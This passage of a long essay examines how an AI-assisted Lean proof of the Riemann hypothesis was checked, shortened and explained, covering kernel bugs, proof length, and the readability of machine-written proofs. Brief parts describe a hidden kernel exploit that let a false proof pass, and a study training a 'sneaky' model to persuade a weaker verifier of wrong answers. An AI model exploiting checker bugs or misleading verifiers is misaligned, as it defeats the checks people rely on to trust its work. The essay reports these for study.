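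Other famous statements are much harder to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right.

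### Strange steps in a valid proof

The check can be valid even if a reader understands none of the millions of lines outside the statement. The critic Nielsen found that a condition called "anyGeometry", which seems to express a geometric property, is true of everything by definition. Nielsen concluded that the code proves only that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself.

Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. A proof that includes the step 2 = 2 can still be valid. Schiller followed the theorem's dependencies through 1,478,219 declarations and found that the proof passes the empty condition along but, as far as the search could detect, never derives anything from it. Nielsen's objection would matter if the kernel had accepted a bad step, but the critique does not identify one. Still, a reader who took the name "anyGeometry" at face value would misunderstand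 what that part of the proof does.

### When the code and the paper differ

Many Lean proofs accompany a paper, and checking the Lean proof may not check the argument in the paper, though people tend to assume it does. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and told it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. The model returned code with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the code, so the check did not reveal the error in the original proof.

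They found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 and published both as a paper and in Lean. The theorem is that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under a suitable force. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest lemma in the code is weaker because it uses *m* + 5. The paper sums terms that shrink like 1/|*k*|³, while the code sums terms that shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, but the higher power requires an extra derivative.

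The check supports the final theorem, but readers who want to use the paper's lemma must still check that lemma themselves. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, and people can still compare a particular lemma with its formal version, as these three did. The Riemann proof avoids the problem only because it has no accompanying paper, and every later explanation of it will need to be compared with the formal proof.

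### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving any positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually gives 1. The disproof was invalid, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, explains how this happened. When users define certain complicated data types, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle them. The kernel did not check any part that was missing from the auxiliary type, so someone could hide an invalid expression there and derive a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated gap, so both checkers accepted the proof. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving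 a short demonstration of the bug.

Independent checkers can catch errors that a proof assistant's kernel misses. Paulson knew of no such case when writing *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) on the Machine Logic blog, which compared a second checker to a towed spare car that turns out to be broken when it is needed. Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in security to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's other criticism is stronger. Lean's kernel includes rules for complicated data types that some other proof assistants derive from simpler principles, and every extra rule is another place for a mistake.

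Lean's developers responded by building checkers and proving that they work. Joachim Breitner, one of them, supervised Claude as it wrote the checker con-leche and a proof of its consistency. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one unless set theory is inconsistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug, so Breitner also used AI to write con-ron, a Rust version, and to prove that it follows the same method.

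The checking is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and Claude produced both con-leche and the Riemann proof. But the Riemann proof could be invalid only if the official kernel, nanoda and the verified checkers all wrongly accepted it. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The remaining doubt is very small, much smaller than what usually remains after human referees have read a long paper.

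### Whether trust in a proof has to be social

The idea that formal checks cannot replace human readers is much older than Lean. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued against attempts to prove programs correct, but they based their case on a claim about mathematics. They describe a proof as a message that a mathematician tries out on colleagues, circulates in draft and sends to referees. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and each success makes the theorem more believable.

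Even careful reading by experts may not be enough without the later stages. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese team of topologists who reached contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in each other's work. A third group then produced a new proof that agreed with the Americans, which settled the matter as far as it was settled.

They argued that formal verifications cannot go through this process because nobody wants to read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines into a verifier and returns to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer could only take this on faith, and they predicted that the word would never appear for a real program. Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor later that year that the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between ignoring verification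 and believing its most naive supporters.

The social process also relies on judgements people make before they check any details. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call this the "smell" of a proof. A clear strategy contributes to a good smell because it makes mistakes easier to repair. AI models can imitate the look of a good proof without the reasoning that used to produce it, so the smell is now a weaker guide and formal checks are more useful.

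Two of the three authors, DeMillo and Lipton, restated the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI's October release. They object that someone has to check the definitions and the checker, and that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct.

Their example of the first problem is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded such cases. The objection is much weaker against the Riemann hypothesis, because its central concept has been stable for generations and experts had settled the formal statement before Alpöge released a proof of it. The objection is stronger against the formal Hodge conjecture.

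On the second point, they cite the Collatz bug and Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compiler can insert flaws invisible in a program's source code. No number of checkers can rule out every hidden flaw, but human checking has the same weakness, as Kempe's mistake showed. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad had already spent months studying it. Some eight hours after the announcement, Vakil wrote that readers, with help from AI models, had reported problems in the proof.

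The Riemann checks do not address the third objection. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-verified proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman similarly says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a Lean check is basically an appeal to authority, and he does not count a result as known until he has studied it and convinced himself. The authority is unusual because anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check, though repeating it gives them only the same verdict.

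The 1979 paper was right that confidence in a proof comes from a community. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, specialists had vetted its statement, and others replied when a critic publicly attacked it. But the paper did not predict that a community could become confident by examining the statement and the checkers, while leaving machines to check the argument itself.

### Being convinced and learning nothing else

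Cryptographers have formalized this separation between conviction and explanation. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Soon afterwards Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to construct such proofs for graph colourings.

Three colours are enough for some maps but not for others, and for a large map it can be very hard to tell which. Suppose that Ana knows a way to colour a particular map with three colours, and wants to convince Ben of this without showing it to him. They proceed in rounds:

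1. Ana swaps the three colours around at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and puts each country's colour in a separate locked box.
2. Ben chooses two neighbouring countries.
3. Ana opens their two boxes, and Ben checks that the colours are different.

If Ana is bluffing, at least one pair of neighbours must fail the test. On a map with 100 borders, Ben therefore has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching her in each round, and her chance of passing 2,000 rounds is below 1 in 500 million. Yet he learns nothing about how to colour the map, because Ana swaps the colours afresh each time and he sees only two different random colours, which he could have picked at random himself. In practice, encryption replaces the boxes, so the secrecy depends on nobody being able to break it.

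The method also works for claims that have nothing to do with maps. Computer scientists know how to turn the claim "this statement has a formal proof of at most so many symbols" into the claim that three colours are enough for a certain map. For the Riemann hypothesis, the map would be enormous. In principle, Alpöge could have used such a method to convince everyone that the hypothesis has a Lean proof without revealing any of it. Number theorists would then have learned only that a proof exists, and would have had nothing to study. Instead, they have the whole argument in a form that hardly anyone can read.

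## Why machine-written proofs are hard to read

The readability of a long proof depends largely on its lemmas and definitions. A lemma lets an author prove something once and use it many times, and a definition gives a short name to something complicated. Logicians have worked out how much longer proofs can become without lemmas, and two studies from late 2026 measure how AI systems use lemmas and earlier results.

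### What a lemma saves

Suppose a climber can reach rung 0 of an endless ladder, and from any rung she can reach the next. Proving directly that she can reach rung 1,024 takes 1,024 applications of this rule. Lemmas make the proof much shorter. Applying the rule twice shows that she can always go up two rungs. Applying that lemma twice shows that she can always go up four. The tenth lemma in the series shows that she can always go up 1,024.

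Logicians call this a cut, meaning a step that proves an intermediate claim and then uses it as an assumption. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove every cut from a proof in standard logic. In the ladder proof, removing the cuts means replacing each use of a lemma with a copy of the lemma's proof, which brings back all 1,024 steps.

Lemmas can save far more than this. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* describes a trick by the logician Robert Solovay that also works on the ladder. Call *x* a level-1 number if, whenever the climber can reach a rung *y*, she can also reach rung *y* + 2*ˣ*. Then 0 is a level-1 number, because 2⁰ = 1 and she can always go up one rung. If *x* is a level-1 number, so is *x* + 1, because two jumps of 2*ˣ* make one jump of 2*ˣ*⁺¹. The level-1 numbers therefore obey the same two rules as the rungs she can reach, so we can repeat the definition. Call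 *x* a level-2 number if adding 2*ˣ* to any level-1 number gives another level-1 number, and so on for higher levels.

Since 0 is a level-5 number, 2⁰ = 1 is a level-4 number. Then 2¹ = 2 is a level-3 number, 2² = 4 is level-2 and 2⁴ = 16 is level-1, so the climber can reach rung 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Starting one level higher would take her to rung 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. Each level adds only a few lines to the proof, while a proof without lemmas needs a step for every rung.

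Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed in 1979 that removing cuts, the steps that let a proof use lemmas, can lengthen proofs faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. With cuts, the proofs of Statman's examples grow only polynomially in size, according to *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016). Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979) gives a formula that has a proof of at most 253 lines, but every proof of it in resolution, a simple proof system without such lemmas, has at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses. The height of the tower depends on how deeply the formulas in the original proof are nested. Buss's *Sharpened lower bounds for cut elimination* (2012) constructs cases where the height equals that depth, less a constant.

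The philosopher George Boolos gave another example in "Don't Eliminate Cut" (1984). His derivation takes a few pages with lemmas, but without them it would not fit in the physical universe (Aryal 2026, *Studying proof data with proof theory*). No one could finish reading the version without lemmas, even though every step would be elementary.

### The domino puzzle without colours

Resolution works with clauses and has one main rule, which derives "*A* or *B*" from "*A* or *v*" and "*B* or not *v*". For example, suppose that domino *p* or domino *q* must cover a certain square, and that *p* and *r* cannot both be on the board. Then *q* is on the board or *r* is not.

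This rule is enough to prove that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, but the proof gets exponentially longer as the board grows. Dantchev and Riis, in *"Planar" tautologies, hard for Resolution*, show that for a board with 2*n* squares on a side, every resolution proof has size at least 2*ᶜⁿ*, where *c* is a positive constant and *n* is large. Dantchev, in *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles*, describes this bound as tight, so only the constant could be improved.

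Dantchev and Riis treat a resolution proof as a strategy in a game. An adversary falsely claims to have covered the board with dominoes. A prover asks whether particular dominoes are on it, and may forget earlier answers to save memory. The length of the proof corresponds to how many different sets of remembered answers the prover needs a plan for.

The adversary's covering must contain a fault, but the adversary can leave its location open, so at first it could be anywhere on the board. Each answer shrinks the region that could contain the fault by at most a constant factor, so at some point this region covers a substantial part of the board but no more than half. To confine the fault there, the prover has to remember answers along the region's border, whose length is proportional to the side of the board. The adversary chose many of the answers at random beforehand, so any one set of remembered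 answers has an exponentially small chance of matching them. A strategy that always wins therefore needs exponentially many such sets.

The colouring argument avoids all this because it introduces an idea that the clauses do not contain. The bound does not apply to proof systems that allow new definitions, such as the running tally of dominoes that Bryant and colleagues used. They also added lemmas, proving once that the tally is carried correctly across a block of squares and then applying the result to every similar block. This kept the proof below a million clauses for boards up to 384 by 384. On boards of about that size and larger, the proof is shorter than the list of clauses that states the problem.

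In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere describe a short route other than colouring. They learned this new argument from a modified solver's proofs, where the important steps stood out because they were unusually short clauses. These clauses ruled out placing one horizontal domino directly above another. Two such dominoes fill a two-by-two square, so two vertical ones could always replace them, and a search for a covering can ignore the horizontal arrangement. Excluding this pattern and one like it gave a proof of 91,665 steps for a 50-by-50 board. In a 2018 competition, no solver had managed the 20-by-20 board within 5,000 seconds.

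### How much repetition AI-written proofs contain

Aryal used the theory of cuts to compare Mathlib with 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. The comparison uses the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks.

Aryal's program calculates how large each proof would be if it repeated an intermediate claim's full proof everywhere it used that claim. It then looks for identical pieces in this expanded version. Proving a repeated piece once and naming it shortens the proof if the copies are long or numerous enough to outweigh the steps that the name adds. For example, naming a 10-step piece that occurs three times removes 20 steps and adds about 4.

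Aryal then compares how much a proof shrinks with the best selection of its author's own claims and how much it would shrink if every worthwhile repetition were named. He measures both reductions in bits, where one bit means that the proof halves in size. Dividing the first total by the second gives the share of the available compression that the authors achieved.

| Source of the proofs | Share realised, all proofs | Share realised, proofs without automation | Proofs that their own intermediate claims make larger |
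|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The column without automation excludes proofs that call Lean's built-in procedures for solving routine problems. These procedures write long, repetitive stretches of proof in which no author can name a piece, and OpenAI's proofs call them more often. Excluding such proofs narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The difficulty of organising longer proofs doesn't fully explain the gap either, because Mathlib does better among proofs of similar size, except the very shortest. The human research projects are a fairer comparison than Mathlib, whose reviewers polish its proofs before accepting them, but there were only 11 projects, from two groups.

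These percentages are shares of a small possible reduction in size. Naming every worthwhile repetition would shrink an expanded OpenAI proof by about 8 per cent on average, and the claims already in the proof shrink it by about 2 per cent. For Mathlib the figures are about 3 and 2 per cent. When Aryal looked at whole lemmas within a project, the difference between OpenAI's library and Mathlib was not significant. This kind of repetition is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a proof runs to millions of lines.

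The measure also detects only exact copies, whereas a mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that covers many different cases. The colouring argument is valuable for this reason. A claim that a proof uses only once makes the proof longer but may still help a reader, and about three-quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once. Aryal's figures show that AI systems organise proofs differently from people, but they are only indirect evidence of how hard the proofs are to read.

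### Euclid's propositions, proved again

A proof can also be hard to follow because it relies on unfamiliar or very basic facts where a human author would cite a well-known theorem. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that derives 465 propositions from a few axioms and definitions.

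Three AI models each proved all 465 propositions. For each proposition, they were given the statement, the axioms, the definitions and all earlier propositions, but no human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Li and colleagues compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English edition. They divided the number of sources both proofs cited by the number cited in at least one of them, so identical lists score 1 and lists with no overlap score 0.

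The three Opus runs scored about 0.68 on average when compared with one another, but only about 0.37 when compared with Heath. Axioms and definitions made up about 40 per cent of Opus's citations and 13 per cent of Heath's. Opus's proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words to Heath's 314, although GPT-6 Astra's averaged only 375.

In proposition 18 of Book V, for example, Euclid proves that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. The proof in Heath's text is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions. The AI proof cites none of them and works directly from the definition of proportion.

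Part of the difference is just in what authors write down. Heath's text often leaves axioms and definitions unmentioned, while the models were told to list everything they used. In about 68 per cent of cases, the Opus proof followed the same route as Heath's, with more or less detail, and in about 27 per cent it took a different one. But the models also cited propositions from further back in the book than Heath did, which is harder to explain as a difference in record-keeping.

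The study has only one human edition for comparison, so it can't show how much two human authors would differ. Li and colleagues suggest that proofs built from basic facts are harder to read. This is plausible, but they did not test it on readers.

### Memory and rewards

Asvin G. attributes the human preference for established results to the limits of human memory. People can keep only a few things in mind and easily lose track of a long chain of reasoning, so they put effort into concepts that shorten the search. Decimal notation, for example, lets a person check whether a number is divisible by 3 by adding up its digits, while Roman numerals offer no such shortcut. A machine that can reliably carry out long calculations gains less from a shortcut and loses little by going back to the definitions.

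The measurements only partly support the idea that AI systems have little use for intermediate results. The typical OpenAI project states 1.2 intermediate claims per 100 steps, more than three times the rate in Mathlib, but it makes less use of each one. Some of these claims may be working notes that helped a model find its next step and then stayed in the finished proof.

Machine-written proofs may also be hard to read because of how the models are trained. Lean can check a formal proof at almost no cost and without a human judge, so AI companies can train models on huge numbers of attempts. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) argues that this process doesn't favour readable proofs, and expects it to produce proofs that nobody could understand in a lifetime. Using a machine doesn't by itself make a proof unreadable. Gamburd also describes a machine-assisted result about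 the equations of fluid flow by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour on the telephone.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Good memory lets a model do without helpful concepts, and rewarding only correctness doesn't train it to supply them. The reward is much easier to change than the model's memory.

### Training models to write for readers

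In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that training a model only to get correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging the solutions it wrote after this training.

The researchers then trained a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the cycle began again.

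Over several rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although no person had taken part in the training. They also became worse at judging the sneaky ones. Because it was also trained for legibility, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone.

Later work on Lean proofs has mostly aimed to shorten them. Aryal's survey includes ProofOptimizer, a model from 2025 that more than halves the length of AI-written proofs of competition problems. Proof-Refactor, from 2026, reorganises generated proofs into reusable lemmas. There are also older methods that do not rely on AI. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014), by the logician Stefan Hetzl and colleagues, describes an algorithm that finds missing lemmas. For one family of statements, every proof without lemmas has more than 2*ⁿ* steps, and the algorithm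 turns the shortest of them into proofs whose length grows only in proportion to *n*.

A shorter proof is not always clearer. A call to one of Lean's automatic procedures can be a single word, which doesn't show why the claim is true. Asking a model for a more familiar style also has little effect. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its citations hardly changed.

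The 2024 experiment rewarded solutions that were easy to check, but checking is only part of understanding. A better reward would depend on what a person or a weaker model can do after studying the proof, such as adapting it to a changed case or repairing a broken step. This would take more time and resources than checking the proof in Lean, but weaker models could do much of the testing, as the verifier did in 2024.

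### Theorems without short proofs

Even a model that always wrote for its readers could not make every proof short. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced the speed-up theorem, which compares a formal system of arithmetic, *S*, with a stronger system that can also reason about more complicated sets. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, some theorems that can be proved in *k* lines in the stronger system need more than *f*(*k*) lines in *S*.

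No computable function of a theorem's length can limit the length of its shortest proof in *S*. If one could, a program could decide whether any given statement has a proof in *S* by trying every possible proof up to the limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle such questions in general.

Gödel's methods let us write down an example. Let *G* be the sentence "*G* has no proof in *S* with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", and assume that *S* is consistent. If *G* had a proof that short, a direct calculation in *S* would confirm that the proof exists and so disprove *G*, making *S* inconsistent. So *G* has no such proof, which means that *G* is true. *S* can also prove *G*, by checking that no string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of *G*, but that proof is too long for anyone to write out.

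Yet the argument for *G* fits into a paragraph because it assumes that *S* is consistent, which *S* itself cannot prove. Anyone who follows the argument understands why *G* is true, even though *S* has no short proof of it.

The same can happen with statements about ordinary mathematical objects. Harvey Friedman found a theorem about finite trees that can be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, but the length of any such proof is at least the number written as a tower of 1,000 twos, each the exponent of the one below. The theorem has a short proof in a stronger system that allows reasoning about infinite sets of numbers.

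None of this shows that the Riemann hypothesis, or any other particular famous theorem, lacks a short proof in the systems that mathematicians use. The 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof only set an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. To show that no short proof exists in Lean, someone would have to rule out every choice of lemmas and definitions, and nobody knows how to do that for a theorem of this kind. Even if someone did, a new axiom or a different system might still shorten the argument. For example, the domino result has no short resolution proof on large boards, but a child can follow the argument from the colours.

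## From a checked proof to an understood one

Lean's developers certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, when nobody could yet explain it. Terence Tao uses the term "digestion" for the work that must follow, which is turning a correct proof into one that people can explain, use and teach. Three months before the proof, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain.

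### Tao's five stages

Tao divides the work on a mathematical problem into five stages:

1. Generation: someone finds a proof.
2. Verification: someone checks that the proof is correct.
3. Exposition: someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Publication: referees and readers accept the result and start to use it.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and with the right proof in place of the first one.

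AI has made generating and verifying proofs much faster. In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online and tried four AI systems on them. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

Tao finds the grammar and formatting of AI exposition almost flawless, though the text often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ones. He expects this to improve, but worries that very polished text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when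 he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. But Tao was an unusually able reader, and people who give up on a difficult text don't learn from it.

The last two stages depend on other mathematicians, so authors and their tools can do little to speed them up. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. AI models learned their mathematics largely from what canonicalization produced.

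An author doesn't have to take part in all five stages. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recalls that Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture as three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Teams of other mathematicians wrote long accounts that checked his arguments and filled in the details, and the community accepted the result on that basis. But Perelman understood his own proof and had written it for people to read.

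### More proofs than readers

When generation gets faster and the later stages don't, proofs pile up in between, which Tao calls proof indigestion. By August 2026, websites that collect open problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them, no expert had volunteered to check the argument, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to check it themselves.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. It later retracted three of them because of a sign error, according to the Xena blog. An expert who needed a week for each manuscript would take about 14 years to read them all. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found most of the papers, and perhaps all, hard to read even for experts. The commentator says a colleague asked Claude for a better version of one paper and got it, and wonders why OpenAI had not done that itself. Some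 of the difficulty therefore came from OpenAI's lack of effort rather than from the mathematics.

The theoretical computer science conference STOC has changed its rules in response to the same problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each requires a video of an author explaining the work. In November the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in earlier years.

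Tao proposes a similar rule for journals. He would not publish a result unless its authors show they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. A talk is better evidence of understanding than a manuscript, since anyone can get a manuscript from a model. It is still weak evidence, because a speaker can rehearse an explanation without being able to adapt it to a changed case. Live questions would reveal this, but a recorded video does not allow them.

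The rule also makes more sense for publication than for release. If Alpöge had kept the Riemann proof to himself until he could lecture on it, nobody else could have started trying to understand it.

### How the Riemann proof became shorter

Alpöge could not have given such a lecture on the day of the release. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained in a four-page note that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding the argument.

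Volunteers immediately began working on the code. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) puts their number at about two hundred. They merged files, repaired what the merging broke and deleted whatever seemed unused. By 26 November they had cut the code from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million, according to *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026).

Little more could have been deleted, because nearly all the code served the final theorems. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that one group of volunteers found that removing all the unused code would save at most about 8 per cent, and that they never got the reduced version to compile. Takamatsu and colleagues took a version that volunteers had already consolidated and traced what its five main theorems depend on. Removing everything else would have shortened its declarations by only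 2.8 per cent.

The large reduction came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code and its readable edition about 300,000, or 478,000 with comments and blank lines. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all of them had accepted it by the next day. Jay says an ordinary 12-core computer can build it in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

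Sernau's group describes its version as based on Alpöge's proof, but hardly any of the old text survives in it. Takamatsu and colleagues looked for declarations that match in name or wording between the new version and the volunteers' version, and found 47 out of 26,018. Nine of those were the theorems and definitions that had to stay the same. Declarations still average about 13.5 lines, but there are 33 times fewer of them. The comparison would miss a lemma that reappeared in different words. Even so, anyone who had spent the first five days studying the old code had to start again with a new text. Sernau's group has not said publicly how it found the shorter proof or how much of the work Claude did.

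Much of the original proof is known mathematics. Jay reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof, and the rest builds the tools for it. Many of these tools are established theories that a human author would have cited, but nobody had yet added them to Mathlib.

The table shows how long it would take to read each version at ten seconds a line, working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year.

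| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original release, 20 November | 17.4 million | 24 years |
| After the volunteers' trimming, 26 November | 13.7 million | 19 years |
| Sernau's readable edition, code only | 300,000 | 21 weeks |
| Sernau's compact edition, code only | 76,000 | 5 to 6 weeks |

So a determined person could now read the whole proof. But ten seconds is only long enough to read a line. The line may use a concept that takes a graduate student a year to learn, and someone who understands every line may still not know why the lines come in that order. The shortest edition is not necessarily the best one to learn from, which is presumably why Sernau's group also wrote a version four times as long. In the description posted with the code, the group wrote "No mathematician has read it through", which Takamatsu and colleagues quote.

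Small improvements have stopped making the proof much shorter. The volunteers adopted Sernau's readable edition as their new starting point and merged more than 2,000 further changes by 27 November. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on a shorter version of his own, found that the proof still had about 480,000 lines. The number of declarations behind the main theorem had fallen by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye thinks that further progress needs a bigger step. If he is right, the proof is like the program that searches for domino coverings, which can get better at choosing placements without ever arriving at the idea of colouring the squares. He also points to a positive number that the code uses but never computes. Someone who wanted to understand that part of the proof would ask what the number is, even though the kernel doesn't need its value.

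### The plan of the argument

Guides to the proof appeared within days and make its plan fairly easy to describe. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into fourteen components, with one hard estimate in arithmetic and a series of well-understood steps from that estimate to the theorem.

The well-understood steps concern a weighted count of the primes up to *x*, which number theorists compare with a smooth prediction. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the difference, and the wave's height grows like *x*ᵝ, where β is the zero's real part. Apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, whose waves shrink as *x* grows, the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½. If any of these zeros lay off the line, either it or its mirror image would lie to the right of the line and produce a wave that outgrows √*x*.

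Because waves go up as well as down, we can exclude such a zero by showing only that the count never *exceeds* the prediction by much more than √*x*, however far it may fall short. A theorem of analysis shows that this works even if several waves partly cancel.

*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) uses a version of the count that includes only primes that do not factor when the whole numbers are enlarged by adding a square root of a negative number −*d*. With *d* = 1, for example, 5 is left out because it factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), while 3 is counted because it does not factor. Leaving out primes could hide the wave from a zero of the zeta function, because related functions then add their own waves. Liu avoids this by choosing a *d* for which those functions have no zeros in the region that matters.

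The hard part that remains is to show that the surplus of primes over the prediction stays close to √*x* or below it. According to Fukui, Alpöge set out to adapt Sergei Stepanov's method from a simpler setting, where mathematicians proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. The task there is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. For a fixed degree, more repetitions give a tighter bound on the number of solutions.

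Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so the proof uses a long chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another, and each link replaces one repetition. For a count up to *x*, the chain has at least √*x* links.

Liu then estimates the volume of a box in a space of very many dimensions, whose edges come from these symmetric functions. The volume cannot be too small, for roughly the reason that two arrows with whole-number coordinates, unless they lie along one line, span a parallelogram with an area of at least 1. Another calculation shows that the volume cannot be too large, and here the primes come in, because every link of the chain lowers this upper limit in proportion to the surplus of primes. Let *R* be the surplus as a fraction of *x*, *m* the number of links, *A* the main term in the logarithm of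 the volume (per dimension), and *E* an allowance for errors. Leaving out many details and some scaling, the two estimates are

*A* − *E* ≤ log volume ≤ *A* − *mR* + *E*.

So *mR* is at most 2*E*, and *R* is at most 2*E*/*m*. Since *m* is at least √*x* and the errors are comparatively small, *R* cannot be much larger than 1/√*x*. The surplus is *x* times *R*, so it cannot be much larger than √*x*, which is the bound that the first part of the argument relies on.

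A person can take in this plan in a few minutes. It explains, for instance, why the chain needs about √*x* links, but not why the errors stay small, and showing that is nearly all the work. In Liu's text, the estimate takes up 600 pages and the steps from it to the theorem about seven.

### The written accounts

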